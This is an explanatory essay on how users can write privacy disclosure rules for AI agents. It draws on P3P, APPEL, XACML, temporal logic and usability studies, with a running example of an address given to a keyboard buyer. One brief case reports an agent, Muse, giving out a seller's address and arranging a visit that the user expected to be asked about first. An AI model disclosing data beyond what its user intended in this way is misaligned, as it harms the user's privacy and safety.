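Some researchers doubt that users have stable privacy preferences that a rule could express. They point to the privacy paradox, the finding that people call privacy important and then give their data away for very little. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to provide their full name and address for a loyalty card. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a similar contradiction among chatbot users, who doubt that their chats are secure but still disclose highly sensitive information in them.

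The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects the premise that behaviour shows what people really want, because a general attitude and a decision in a particular context are different things. Someone can care about privacy and still think a supermarket discount is worth an address. Other critics argue that companies manipulate people into disclosing. Both objections are reasons for an agent not to ignore a user's stated rule and blindly copy the user's behaviour. Solove's is also a reason not to derive rules from a general question about privacy. The rule "Give the neighbourhood until I confirm" concerns a particular disclosure, so it is less exposed to the privacy paradox, the gap between stated attitudes and behaviour, than "I value my privacy".

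Another explanation, from Cofone, is that people can't settle on a preference in advance because they don't know what will happen to their data. The usual rival explanation is temptation. People who expect to give in to temptation gain by committing early, like a gambler who leaves the credit cards at home, while people who lack information gain by waiting. Cofone therefore put a price on committing early and a price on waiting.

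The 357 participants could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if a website published their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it didn't. They could choose at once, or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Waiting didn't delay the voucher. One group could do either without penalty, members of a second lost a dollar if they waited, and members of a third lost a dollar if they chose at once.

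| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose publication at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Charging for an early choice changed behaviour far more than charging for a late one, and Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation. The figures support this only weakly. With no charge, 78% already chose at once, so a charge for waiting could change few people's choices. Many in the third group may simply have wanted the extra dollar. The direct comparison is between the 14% who paid to wait and the 10% who paid to lock in their privacy, and that gap is too small to mean much in groups of about 120.

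The 35 people in the bottom row (29%) accepted $6 and publication, when they could have had $7 and publication by answering an email a week later. Cofone suggests that some people in the uncharged group wanted to get the decision over with, and these 35 apparently gave up a dollar to do so. So even if waiting for more information is sensible, many users will dislike an agent that keeps asking them questions.

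### A mistake or a changed mind

Suppose a seller lets the agent give their address to confirmed buyers, but later objects when it does. The seller may have misunderstood the rule when setting it, or may have changed their mind after a burglary. A clearer interface could prevent the misunderstanding, but a seller who changed their mind only needs an easy way to change the rule. Counting both cases as user error would exaggerate how badly people write rules.

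The studies differ in how well they can tell these apart.

| Study | What it compares | What else could explain a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | an existing photo setting with the user's present wish | the user changed their mind after choosing the setting |
| Madejski and colleagues | existing settings with present wishes, confirmed by the user | the same, although nearly all users believed that their settings suited them |
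| Wu and colleagues | a permission with the researchers' list of needed data | the user knowingly shared more or less than the task needed |
| Zhang and colleagues | a chosen reply with the user's harm ratings minutes later | the rating questions created a concern the user did not have before |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users' answers may change over time, or that users may not have thought a setting through. A change of mind explains the Columbia students' case less well, because 95% of them thought their settings still matched what they wanted. Whatever they had wanted when they chose the settings, most were wrong about the settings' current effect.

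People's answers change even in short studies, where their circumstances stay largely the same. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found about 75% agreement between people's earlier preferences and what happened to the same actions later in the same session. People evidently form or change some of their preferences when they see the actual request.

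A study that separated these causes would have to begin on the day the user writes the rule. Researchers would describe several concrete cases, such as a confirmed buyer who sends a brother, and ask what the user wants to happen and what the user thinks the rule will do. If the rule does something other than what the user expects, the user misunderstood it when writing it. Repeating a few cases in the same session would show how much the user's answers normally vary. Months later, the researchers would ask about the same cases again and ask what had changed in the user's life. If the answers then differed by much more than they had in the first session, that would suggest the user had changed their mind.

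Robb's case looks like a misunderstanding, since he says he expected Muse to ask him again before it arranged a visit. But he described that expectation after the buyer had visited. If the setup screen had shown him the reply a buyer would receive, with his address in it, he could have objected before anyone set out.

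## Matching the user's terms to a recipient's promises, as P3P tried to do

A preview of the agent's message can show a user what the recipient will learn, but not what the recipient will do with it. In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adopted the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which dealt with this later use. Under P3P, a website published its promises about personal data in a machine-readable format. The user's browser stored the user's terms, compared them with the promises, and then went ahead, refused or asked the user.

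*A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)* (Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori, 2002) describes what happens when a browser requests a page. The response points to a file that lists which policy covers which part of the site. The browser fetches the policy for that page, evaluates it against the user's rules and acts on the result.

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives an example that shows the advantage of matching a user's terms to a site's promises. Claudia is buying from an online catalogue, and the checkout page asks for her name, address, card number and telephone number. The shop's policy limits their use to completing the order. If Claudia has told her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number, she will get a warning here and at every other shop that asks for it, whatever the shop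 promises. If she has told it to warn her only when the number would go to third parties or be used for anything besides completing the order, she can finish the purchase without a warning.

Under the specification, a program that fills in forms automatically should also release data only if the policy fits the user's preferences and the request fits the policy. The second check catches a shop whose form asks for a date of birth that its policy doesn't list.

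### The keyboard rule in P3P's vocabulary

A P3P policy consists mainly of statements, each listing some data and the purposes, recipients and retention period that apply to it. The site chooses most of these from fixed lists.

| Element | Choices | What a keyboard buyer would promise |
|---|---|---|
| Data | dozens of standard items in 17 categories | the seller's street address |
| Purpose | 12 | `current`: to complete this transaction |
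| Recipient | 6 | `ours`: only the buyer and anyone acting for the buyer |
| Retention | 5 | `stated-purpose`: no longer than the transaction requires |

A private buyer would never have published a P3P policy, so suppose the user is selling the keyboard to a second-hand dealer with a website. The user writes the terms in APPEL, the preference language that W3C drafted alongside P3P. An APPEL ruleset is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a pattern with a behaviour, and the agent follows the first rule whose pattern matches the dealer's policy. The behaviours are `request` (go ahead), `limited` (go ahead, but send only what is essential) and `block`. A rule can also require the agent to prompt the user before going ahead.

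```xml
<appel:RULESET>
  <!-- Refuse a dealer who would pass the address on -->
  <appel:RULE behavior="block">
    <POLICY><STATEMENT>
      <RECIPIENT appel:connective="or">
        <same/> <delivery/> <public/>
        <unrelated/> <other-recipient/> <extension/>
      </RECIPIENT>
      <DATA-GROUP>
        <DATA ref="#user.home-info.postal.street"/>
      </DATA-GROUP>
    </STATEMENT></POLICY>
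  </appel:RULE>
  <!-- Ask me about any other request for the address -->
  <appel:RULE behavior="request" prompt="yes">
    <POLICY><STATEMENT>
      <DATA-GROUP>
        <DATA ref="#user.home-info.postal.street"/>
      </DATA-GROUP>
    </STATEMENT></POLICY>
  </appel:RULE>
  <!-- Allow everything else -->
  <appel:RULE behavior="request">
    <appel:OTHERWISE/>
  </appel:RULE>
</appel:RULESET>
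```

To limit the purpose too, the user would need another blocking rule that lists the eleven purposes other than `current`.

The ruleset covers onward sharing, which the user's original rule left out, but it can't express the central condition, that the user has confirmed a pickup. The software that evaluates APPEL rules receives only the site's web address and its policy, and neither records that confirmation. The prompt is the nearest substitute, but the user then has to answer it at every request instead of relying on a standing rule. The ruleset also can't disclose only the neighbourhood until then, because none of the behaviours replaces an answer with a less detailed one. P3P divides a postal address into street, city and postcode, so a dealer could ask for the postcode alone, but the user can't make that choice for the dealer.

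### Rules that looked right and weren't

Even the terms APPEL could express were easy to get wrong. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2003), in *An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P*, describe faults they found while testing their own P3P software at IBM. Their example is Jack, a user who accepts only two purposes: completing the current transaction, and analysis under a pseudonym.

Jack begins with a rule that allows a site if any statement in its policy lists only those purposes. But a policy can contain several statements, so the rule also allows a shop that lists the current transaction in one statement and telemarketing in another, and Jack unknowingly agrees to telemarketing. He then tries a rule that requires the policy to contain nothing except statements like the first. This blocks many acceptable sites, because policies usually contain other elements too, such as the company's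 contact details.

Jack then reverses the rule and lists the ten purposes he rejects. This works until a site uses P3P's extension mechanism to define its own purpose, such as "telemarketing-home", which isn't on his list, so he has to block extensions as well.

Jack would also let a shop analyse his individual purchases as long as it doesn't share the data. Expressing this in APPEL takes two blocking rules, which together list ten excluded purposes and six excluded recipients. This is because APPEL's basic design lets a user combine conditions only where the structure of a P3P policy already joins them.

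Specialists made the same mistakes, several of which appeared in a sample ruleset in W3C's own draft, according to Agrawal and colleagues. The draft also advised authors to put rules that allow a site before rules that block one. Since the first matching rule decides the outcome, a loose rule at the top can let through a policy that a later rule would have blocked. W3C's *Improvements to APPEL language* (2003), a proposal for further work, called for a language in which a rule treats all policies with the same meaning alike. APPEL did not guarantee this, because a rule's result could depend on whether a site made the same promises in one statement or two.

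The IBM researchers' replacement, XPref, keeps the ordered rules but expresses each condition in XPath, an existing language for selecting parts of a structured document. Jack's first preference becomes a single condition that every purpose in the policy must be one of the two he accepts. The researchers also give an algorithm that translates APPEL rules into XPref, so users would lose nothing by switching.

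XPref fixes the logic, but a policy that lists no purposes also satisfies "every purpose is acceptable", so a safe rule must require at least one purpose. XPref still tests only the site's policy, so it can't express the pickup condition any better than APPEL can. Jack's problems apply to any disclosure rule. If a new recipient or purpose appears, a list of forbidden ones won't block it, while a list of permitted ones will, even if the user would have accepted it.

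### Twelve boxes and a bird

Few people would write either language by hand. Privacy Bird, a free Internet Explorer add-on from AT&T, gave users a settings window. *Use of a P3P User Agent by Early Adopters* reports that Privacy Bird's developers, Cranor, Arjula and Guduru, thought a choice for every combination of P3P terms would overwhelm users. They used surveys and earlier prototypes to pick the terms that American internet users seemed to care about most. They also grouped related terms and replaced expert vocabulary with plainer words.

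This left twelve conditions that could trigger a warning, each with a box to tick. A user could also choose a high, medium or low setting, which ticked the corresponding boxes so the user could see what the setting meant. Experts could import rules written in a limited version of APPEL, and an organisation could distribute its own recommended settings that way.

A bird icon in the browser's title bar was green if the site's policy matched the user's preferences, red if it didn't, and yellow if the site had no P3P policy.

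People downloaded Privacy Bird about 20,000 times in six months. In August 2002 the developers invited 2,000 users who had volunteered for studies to fill in a questionnaire, and 331 did. Many reported reading privacy policies more often and doing more to protect their privacy. Vega (2009) reports in *Privacy Preferences*, a set of course slides on the developers' later work, that 88% changed their online behaviour. That figure is a poor guide to what most people would do, because the respondents had sought out a privacy tool and agreed to answer questions about it, and they were 84% male and better educated than American internet users in general.

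According to Vega's slides, users also saw the yellow bird at most websites, so the software usually had no policy to compare with their settings. Cranor and colleagues concluded that the small number of participating sites severely limited what such software could do. When the software did have a policy to compare, it could give puzzling warnings, which users had good reason to start ignoring. Wall (2002), for example, complained on a W3C mailing list that at the default medium setting the bird turned red on W3C's own P3P page, which collected nothing from visitors.

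### Compact policies and Internet Explorer's filter

Internet Explorer brought P3P to far more people and gave websites a reason to adopt it. Versions 6 to 8 read compact policies, which are strings of three- and four-letter codes that summarise what a site does with cookies (the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser). At the default setting, the browser rejected a cookie from a third party, such as an advertising network, if it had no compact policy. It also rejected the cookie if the codes indicated that the third party collected identifying information without giving the user a choice.

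In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used a program to check them for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions. They found errors in 11,176 of them, or about 34%. Internet Explorer's default setting would not have blocked cookies for 98% of the faulty policies.

The filter looked only for combinations of codes it classed as unsatisfactory. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check that the required ones were there. Yet in P3P a site lists only what it does, so leaving out a kind of data amounts to a promise not to collect it. Amazon's compact policy was the meaningless code "AMZN", and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK". The filter could therefore block an advertising network's cookies if the network published no policy or an honest one, but allow them if it published a meaningless one.

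Website administrators copied strings that worked. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid three-code policy to get round a technical problem in Internet Explorer, and Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, almost a quarter of all the faulty policies. A blog post offered another string that would get a cookie past any privacy setting. It appeared 4,360 times and contained none of the errors the program could detect. The researchers checked 30 of the sites that used it and could find no privacy policy on fifteen of them. None of the other fifteen had a policy that properly matched the codes.

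Some of the errors were honest mistakes, such as swapped letters, but the researchers think most came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter without considering accuracy. They suggest that a browser that rejected malformed policies would have given companies a reason to correct them. Harder-to-detect errors might then have increased, however, and the string from the blog shows how easily that could happen.

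P3P's designers had anticipated the trick. In January 2002, before W3C had formally adopted P3P, Cranor (2002) objected on the mailing list to a proposed extra code that basically meant "just kidding" and that Internet Explorer 6 would ignore. Cranor argued that a site using the code would still be making the promise, and that many people expected the US Federal Trade Commission to consider it deceptive. Regulators from several countries agreed that year that P3P policies were legally binding. But by 2010, the commission had not acted against any company over a false machine-readable policy.

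### Why P3P failed

Low adoption is the most visible reason P3P failed. On 6 May 2003, Cranor and other researchers found P3P policies on 538 of 5,856 websites, or about 9%. In 2006 W3C's working group did not make version 1.1 a full standard because too few implementers supported it, and W3C retired P3P in 2018. Adoption stayed low because sites gained little from publishing a policy while few users had software that read it, and users gained little from the software while few sites had policies.

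Complexity damaged P3P. An earlier study that Leon and colleagues cite found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full P3P policies. It also compared the P3P policy with the ordinary privacy policy at 21 popular sites and found conflicts at every one. But a simpler P3P probably wouldn't have survived either. Do Not Track, a later browser signal, made only one request, not to track the user, and it also failed. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, attribute both failures to a lack of enforcement.

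The compact policies support that explanation. Internet Explorer's filter gave sites an incentive to take part, and its users didn't have to configure anything. But sites published thousands of false or meaningless policies, because a policy only had to pass the filter and nobody checked whether it was true. The P3P specification states that it has no technical means of making sites keep their promises and leaves that to law and self-regulation. More participating sites and simpler rules would have made P3P more convenient, but users still could not have relied on the promises.

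### Signals and terms in 2026

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works without matching. The browser adds a short signal, `Sec-GPC: 1`, to every request to opt the user out of the sale or sharing of their personal information. The site doesn't have to publish any promise, because the obligation comes from the law. Californians have a legal right to opt out this way, and California will require every browser to include the signal from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions. Kochar and colleagues describe compliance as improving steadily but slowly. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, points out that one of them, Sebastian Zimmeck, also co-wrote the draft GPC specification.

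GPC's legal force comes with a very small vocabulary. The keyboard seller can use it to tell an online marketplace not to sell their address to advertisers, but not to tell an agent to withhold the address from a buyer until the seller has confirmed the pickup. GPC also isn't aimed at private buyers.

IEEE 7012, a standard for machine-readable personal privacy terms, keeps P3P's idea of agreed terms but reverses the roles. The user's software offers the user's terms, and the company's software accepts or declines them. A record of the acceptance would be closer to a contract than a site's general privacy policy is. The record wouldn't show whether the company kept to the terms, and companies that can decline need a reason to accept strict ones.

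AI agents make both approaches harder to apply because the data can pass through many parties. A browser is a single point that can send a signal with every request. An agent that books a trip may pass the user's name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first agent in this chain.

Kochar and colleagues found that neither of the two main agent protocols has a field for privacy preferences. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Of 22 large technology and AI companies they examined, 16 use MCP in their own products and 5 use A2A. If the keyboard seller's agent sends the address to a courier's tool to get a price, it has no standard way to specify in the message that the courier may use the address only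 for the quote.

The products themselves offer patchy controls. In October 2026 the researchers went through the documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 of these companies:

| Control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of use for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of review by human staff | 6 of 30 |

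Only 40% of the settings and actions in the audit had a documented default, so users often can't tell what happens if they do nothing. The audit covers what companies document, not whether the controls work. It may also have missed settings that are visible only after logging in or outside the United States.

The researchers built eight prototypes to show that a preference could travel with the data, carried in a general-purpose "meta" field that both protocols already have. In a travel-planning prototype, the user's agent attached the preference to every message and tool call. The tool server then refused to save the trip to the user's profile, and the user still got the same itinerary as without the preference. In another prototype, an agent researched a phone across eight technology publishers. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the agent's requests, but the language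 model provider's log hardly changed.

The prototypes show that the protocols can carry a preference, but not whether companies would obey it, because the researchers wrote the software at both ends. An ordinary courier has no reason to make its tool look for an unfamiliar entry in the meta field, and Rijo notes that nothing in the paper obliges any company to adopt the scheme. Compliance is also difficult to check. Users can inspect their own computers to see whether an agent has kept the data from a session, but they have to take a company's word for what remains on its servers.

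A standard field would help with the courier, whose promise about purpose, retention and onward sharing could have legal weight. The seller's agent should treat a missing or unreadable promise as no promise, which Internet Explorer's filter failed to do. The pickup condition doesn't depend on a promise. Before releasing the address, the user's own software can check whether the user has confirmed, if the rule is written in an access-control language such as XACML.

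## Writing access rules a program can evaluate, from XACML to Cedar

Unlike P3P software, which could test only what a site promised, an access rule can also test facts about the situation, such as whether the user has confirmed a pickup. In attribute-based access control, a program decides whether to allow an action by checking attributes, the recorded characteristics of the people involved, the data, the action and the surroundings. Older role-based systems mainly check a person's role, so a hospital that lets doctors read charts lets every doctor read every patient's chart. With attributes, the rule can also require that the patient be in that doctor's care. The keyboard rule needs a similar extra test, because "buyer" is a role and most buyers should not get the address.

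The best-known standard language for such rules is XACML, which the standards body OASIS first published in 2003. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is the corrected text of version 3.0. XACML is meant for large organisations in which the legal, personnel and IT departments each set some of the rules. But the standard also mentions a personal privacy use, in which the owner of the information sets part of the policy and the company that holds it sets the rest.

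### One program decides, another enforces

XACML separates the policy decision point, which decides whether a request is allowed, from the policy enforcement point, which enforces that decision. Suppose the keyboard seller's agent drafts a reply that contains the street address. The enforcement point, a program that every outgoing message must go through, holds the reply and checks with the decision point whether this buyer may have the address. The decision point finds the rules that apply and requests any facts it lacks, such as the pickup status in the marketplace app's records. It returns one of four answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (an error or a missing fact prevented a decision).

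The decision point uses the recorded facts, not the conversation, so a buyer can't change the outcome by being persuasive. This is deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same rules and facts always produce the same answer. It fails if the agent can send messages another way, for example through an email account that bypasses the enforcement point.

A basic enforcement point must obey Permit and Deny, but the standard doesn't define how it handles the other two answers. A "deny-biased" enforcement point releases data only if the answer is Permit, while a "permit-biased" one releases it unless the answer is Deny. Disclosure rules need a deny-biased enforcement point, because otherwise any request the user forgot to cover would succeed.

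### The keyboard rule in pseudo-XACML

Every XACML rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny. Its target picks out the requests it applies to, and its condition can add a further test. Rules belong to a policy, which has its own target and a method for combining the rules' answers. Rules and policies can also carry obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must perform along with the decision. Real XACML is very long, but the keyboard rule comes down to this:

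```text
POLICY "street address in the keyboard sale"
  Target:      data = user's street address
               action = disclose
               recipient's role = buyer
  Combine by:  deny-unless-permit

  RULE 1 "confirmed buyer"
    Condition: the user has confirmed this recipient's pickup
               AND purpose = collect the keyboard
    Effect:    Permit

  Obligation on Deny: give the neighbourhood instead
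```

Under deny-unless-permit, the policy returns Permit if any rule does, and Deny otherwise. XACML passes on an obligation only from a rule or policy whose own decision matches the final one. Rule 1 never returns Deny, so the obligation belongs to the policy instead.

Unlike APPEL, XACML can express both the confirmation and the fallback to the neighbourhood. However, the obligation "give the neighbourhood instead" has no standard definition, so the policy writer and the developer of the enforcement point have to agree on what it means.

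XACML can also support escalation. The rule's author can mark the confirmation as a required fact. If the app has no record of it, the decision point can return Indeterminate and name the missing fact. The enforcement point can then prompt the user, add the reply to the request and resubmit it.

The policy doesn't cover couriers, so if one asks for the address, the policy's target doesn't match and the result is NotApplicable, even though the policy uses deny-unless-permit. OASIS recommends a policy that turns such results into Deny, which the user can achieve by applying deny-unless-permit to the whole set of policies.

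### When two rules disagree

Suppose the user now adds a sensible-sounding second rule, "don't give my street address to strangers":

```text
  RULE 2 "strangers"
    Condition: recipient is not in the user's contacts
    Effect:    Deny
```

Most buyers of a second-hand keyboard are strangers. When the user confirms a stranger's pickup, Rule 1 returns Permit and Rule 2 returns Deny, so the answer depends on the combining algorithm. Under deny-overrides, one Deny outweighs any number of Permits, and permit-overrides does the reverse. First-applicable, like APPEL, uses the first rule that applies.

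| Buyer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, Rule 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed stranger | Permit | Deny | **Deny** | **Permit** | **Permit** |
| Unconfirmed stranger | NotApplicable | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Confirmed friend | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Unconfirmed friend | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
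| Stranger, confirmation record unavailable | Indeterminate | Deny | Deny | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

First-applicable returns Deny for the confirmed stranger if Rule 2 comes first. Deny-overrides is the cautious choice, but it makes the keyboard almost impossible to sell from home. Permit-overrides gives the buyer the address, and would do so even if the user had meant Rule 2 as an absolute ban.

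Under the policy's original setting, deny-unless-permit, Rule 2 has no effect, because Rule 1 still permits the confirmed stranger and everyone else is denied by default. That default is enough if the user only wants to keep the address from people who happen to ask. But if the user wants no stranger ever to have it, the two rules contradict each other and the user has to choose between them.

OASIS advises rule writers to be careful with exceptions, partly because the data a rule needs can be missing. For example, a user might write "give confirmed buyers the address, unless I have blocked them" as a Permit rule and a Deny rule under deny-overrides. If the list of blocked people fails to load, XACML by default treats it as empty, and a blocked buyer gets the address. If the list is marked as required, the result is Indeterminate instead, and a deny-biased enforcement point withholds the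 address.

### What the rules need from the agent's surroundings

A program can test the policy's terms "street address", "this recipient" and "purpose" only if something has already labelled the data, identified the recipient and recorded the purpose.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested how much depends on the labels, using a rule-based gate for a language-model assistant that retrieves a clinic's documents. Each document's label gave its sensitivity category and the roles allowed to receive it. For sensitive documents, the gate also required a recorded relationship between the requester and the person the document was about. With labels written by hand, the gate gave the intended answer for all 2,520 possible disclosures of 105 invented documents to 24 requesters.

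The researchers then had language models write the labels, using seven configurations of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The models chose the same sensitivity category as the human on 78% to 86% of the documents, but the same set of permitted roles on only 23% to 80%. With the models' labels, the gate wrongly released between 9 and 64 items and wrongly withheld between 26 and 100.

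One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreement. But when each model configuration labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the gate's decisions changed from one run to another.

Thornton and colleagues argue that a better model wouldn't solve this, because a document's content doesn't determine who should receive it. Newer models may well be more consistent, but the argument seems right for personal rules too. A model can recognise a street address in a draft message, but it can't tell from the draft whether this seller lets confirmed buyers have it. The researchers suggest that a model should describe the content and an accountable person should approve who may receive it, though they haven't tested this.

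Purpose is harder to establish than data type because it is usually only someone's claim. *Item 60 (Define standard "purpose" attributes)*, a 2004 message to the XACML mailing list signed Tim, proposed recording one purpose for the data and another for the action. The data's purpose is the reason it was collected, which the owner should know about and consent to. A rule could then compare that with the action's purpose, the reason for the current request.

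A later message to the list, *Broken Rule in Privacy Policy Profile*, pointed out two problems with the official example of that comparison in an earlier version of OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Privacy Policy Profile Version 1.0* (2015). The rule contained a technical error, and it didn't match its own description. According to the description, the rule denied access unless the purposes matched, but the rule instead permitted access if they matched, which means another rule could still allow access when they differed.

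### Where free text causes trouble

A web form has a field called "street address", a known company behind it and often a stated reason. In a marketplace chat, by contrast, the agent's reply is a single string of text, and "it's the blue door opposite the bakery" gives away the address without containing it. The recipient can also be unclear, as when a buyer with an account name writes that a brother will collect the keyboard and asks the agent to text him the details. If the buyer says the address is for the pickup, the gate can only record that the buyer said so.

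Checking what the agent reads doesn't solve the problem either. The clinic gate withholds documents from the assistant, but Thornton and colleagues don't cover what the assistant repeats from earlier in a conversation. In the keyboard sale, the agent may properly read the address to answer a confirmed buyer. If the address is still in its memory when a second buyer writes, a gate on the stored address can't stop the agent from disclosing it.

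The designer can avoid some of this by keeping the address away from the language model. The agent would write "You can collect it from [street address]" and the enforcement point would fill in the blank only for a confirmed buyer. The blank labels the data, and the app already knows which account will receive the message. The agent could still mention the bakery if it has learned about it elsewhere.

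### Rules about past and future events

The confirmation in Rule 1 is a past event, but XACML represents it only as a current fact that the app supplies. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) put events into the rules themselves. They expressed some of contextual integrity in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened, what always holds and what must happen later. Compared with role-based access control and P3P, their rules focus more on whom the information is about, how people pass it on, and past and future actions.

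The basic event in their model is one party sending another a message that contains some kind of information about someone. A positive norm allows such a message if certain conditions hold, and a negative norm forbids it unless they hold. An acceptable message must satisfy at least one positive norm and all the negative ones. Written in this style, the condition on giving out the street address is:

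```text
ALWAYS:
  IF   send(agent, buyer, message)
       AND contains(message, user, street address)
  THEN (NOT ended(buyer)) SINCE confirmed(user, buyer)
```

"A since B" is true if B happened and A has held from then on. Here the formula requires that the user, rather than anyone else, confirmed this buyer's pickup and that nothing ended the arrangement afterwards. "Ended" covers collection and cancellation. After a cancellation, the condition is false until the user confirms again.

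The same logic can express duties that follow a disclosure, such as "whenever the agent gives out my address, it must later tell me who received it". Without a deadline, this rule is hard to check, because an agent that hasn't yet told the user might still do so tomorrow. Adding "within an hour" lets the user check a log to see whether the agent complied. XACML's obligations cover some of these duties, but they only specify actions for the enforcement point, not how a sequence of events should unfold.

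Barth and colleagues found that their model could express many of the privacy ideas in American laws on health records, children's data and banking. For one seller, temporal logic is most useful for working out when the app should change the pickup status. The app can set the status when the user confirms and clear it on collection or cancellation, and an ordinary access rule can then use that status. Temporal logic doesn't help with free text, because someone still has to determine what each message contains.

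### Can non-experts write such rules?

Few users will write temporal logic or XACML themselves, so it matters whether an interface can help them produce the same rules. *Designing Natural Language and Structured Entry Methods for Privacy Policy Authoring* (Karat, Karat and colleagues, 2005) describes SPARCLE, a prototype built for organisations. A policy author could type rules in English, and a parser identified each rule's user category, action, data category, purpose, condition and obligation. The author could also choose these parts from lists. SPARCLE kept the English and structured versions synchronised and marked missing parts, for example by showing "none found" for a missing purpose.

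To test the two methods, the researchers recruited 36 employees of a large IT company who had never written a privacy policy. Each participant wrote rules for three scenarios from healthcare, government and banking. They wrote the first set however they liked, then one in English with a guide to the parts of a rule and one using the lists. Half the participants did the last two in the opposite order. Each scenario had five or six rules, and the researchers scored the percentage of required parts that each participant included correctly.

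| Method | Parts correct | Average time | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English without a guide | about 42% | 910 seconds | 4.0 |
| English with a guide | 75% | 814 seconds | 4.7 |
| Choosing from lists | 80% | 992 seconds | 4.6 |

The guide and the lists both helped greatly, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Practice may explain some of the gain, since everyone did the unguided task first, but Karat and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the methods because participants got no feedback on their rules.

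Even 80% is not very good for rules that a program will enforce literally. If errors were independent, a rule with four parts would be entirely correct only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Omitting "only after I have confirmed" loses one point in this scoring, even though that condition is the most important part of the keyboard rule. The participants were also copying a policy from a description, which is easier than deciding what they wanted.

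The study scored rules one at a time, so it didn't measure how people cope when rules interact. According to *Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, the usual list of rules doesn't show who belongs to which group or which rules conflict. In *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) proposed a table instead, with people and groups along the top and files and folders down the side. Each cell is green or red depending on what the rules together allow, and a policy author changes a permission by clicking on its cell. A grid for the keyboard seller would immediately show a red cell for a confirmed stranger under deny-overrides.

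### Conflicts that a better screen can't fix

A clear display doesn't help much if the underlying rules make the user's task harder. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues tested this in *More than skin deep* (2011), and an earlier technical report, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (2009), gives the details. The 54 participants were students in technical subjects who had never been system administrators. They played a teaching assistant managing a music department's files, with about 500 users and groups and about 500 files and folders.

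The researchers compared two ways of settling conflicts. In Windows, if a rule for one person conflicts with a rule for a group that person belongs to, and both concern the same file, Deny wins. The researchers' alternative lets the more specific rule win and uses Deny only when neither is more specific. Eighteen participants used the grid with the specific-first method, eighteen used the grid with the Windows method, and eighteen used the ordinary Windows screens. Six of the twelve tasks tested conflicts:

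| Task | Grid, specific-first | Grid, Windows method | Windows screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles: joins a barred group but keeps his own access | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent: joins a barred group and should lose his access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance: a rule for him bars a folder, a rule for his group allows a file in it; he should not see the file | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria: a conflict like Lance's, but she should have access | 61% | 83% | 39% |
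| Jana: belongs to an allowed group and a barred group; she should have access | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo: a conflict like Jana's | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six tasks | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who completed the task correctly without making unnecessary changes. With the Windows method, the grid improved overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Changing the method as well added nearly 29 points.

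Jana's task shows why. Many participants added a rule allowing her to use the file. Under the Windows method, the group's Deny rule still overrode it, so the red cell in the grid stayed red however often they clicked it. They would have had to remove Jana from the group or change the rule for everyone in it. Under the specific-first method, a single click in the grid gave her access.

The average doesn't prove that specific-first is better overall, because the six tasks were a balanced set and nobody knows how often each kind of conflict arises in practice. Kent's task matters more for disclosure than the average suggests, because an old permission for one person can stay in force despite a new ban on that person's group. Reeder and colleagues consider this a slight security risk that is probably worth taking for many applications, particularly if the grid makes the leftover permission visible.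 The risk might be unacceptable to a user who has just banned all former flatmates from seeing a new address, since one of them with an old permission could still see it.

Specific-first would give the right answer for the keyboard sale. A rule about one confirmed buyer is narrower than a rule about all strangers, so the buyer would get the address. XACML has no standard algorithm that picks the narrower rule, but first-applicable has the same effect if the author puts narrow rules at the top. An author could also define a new algorithm.

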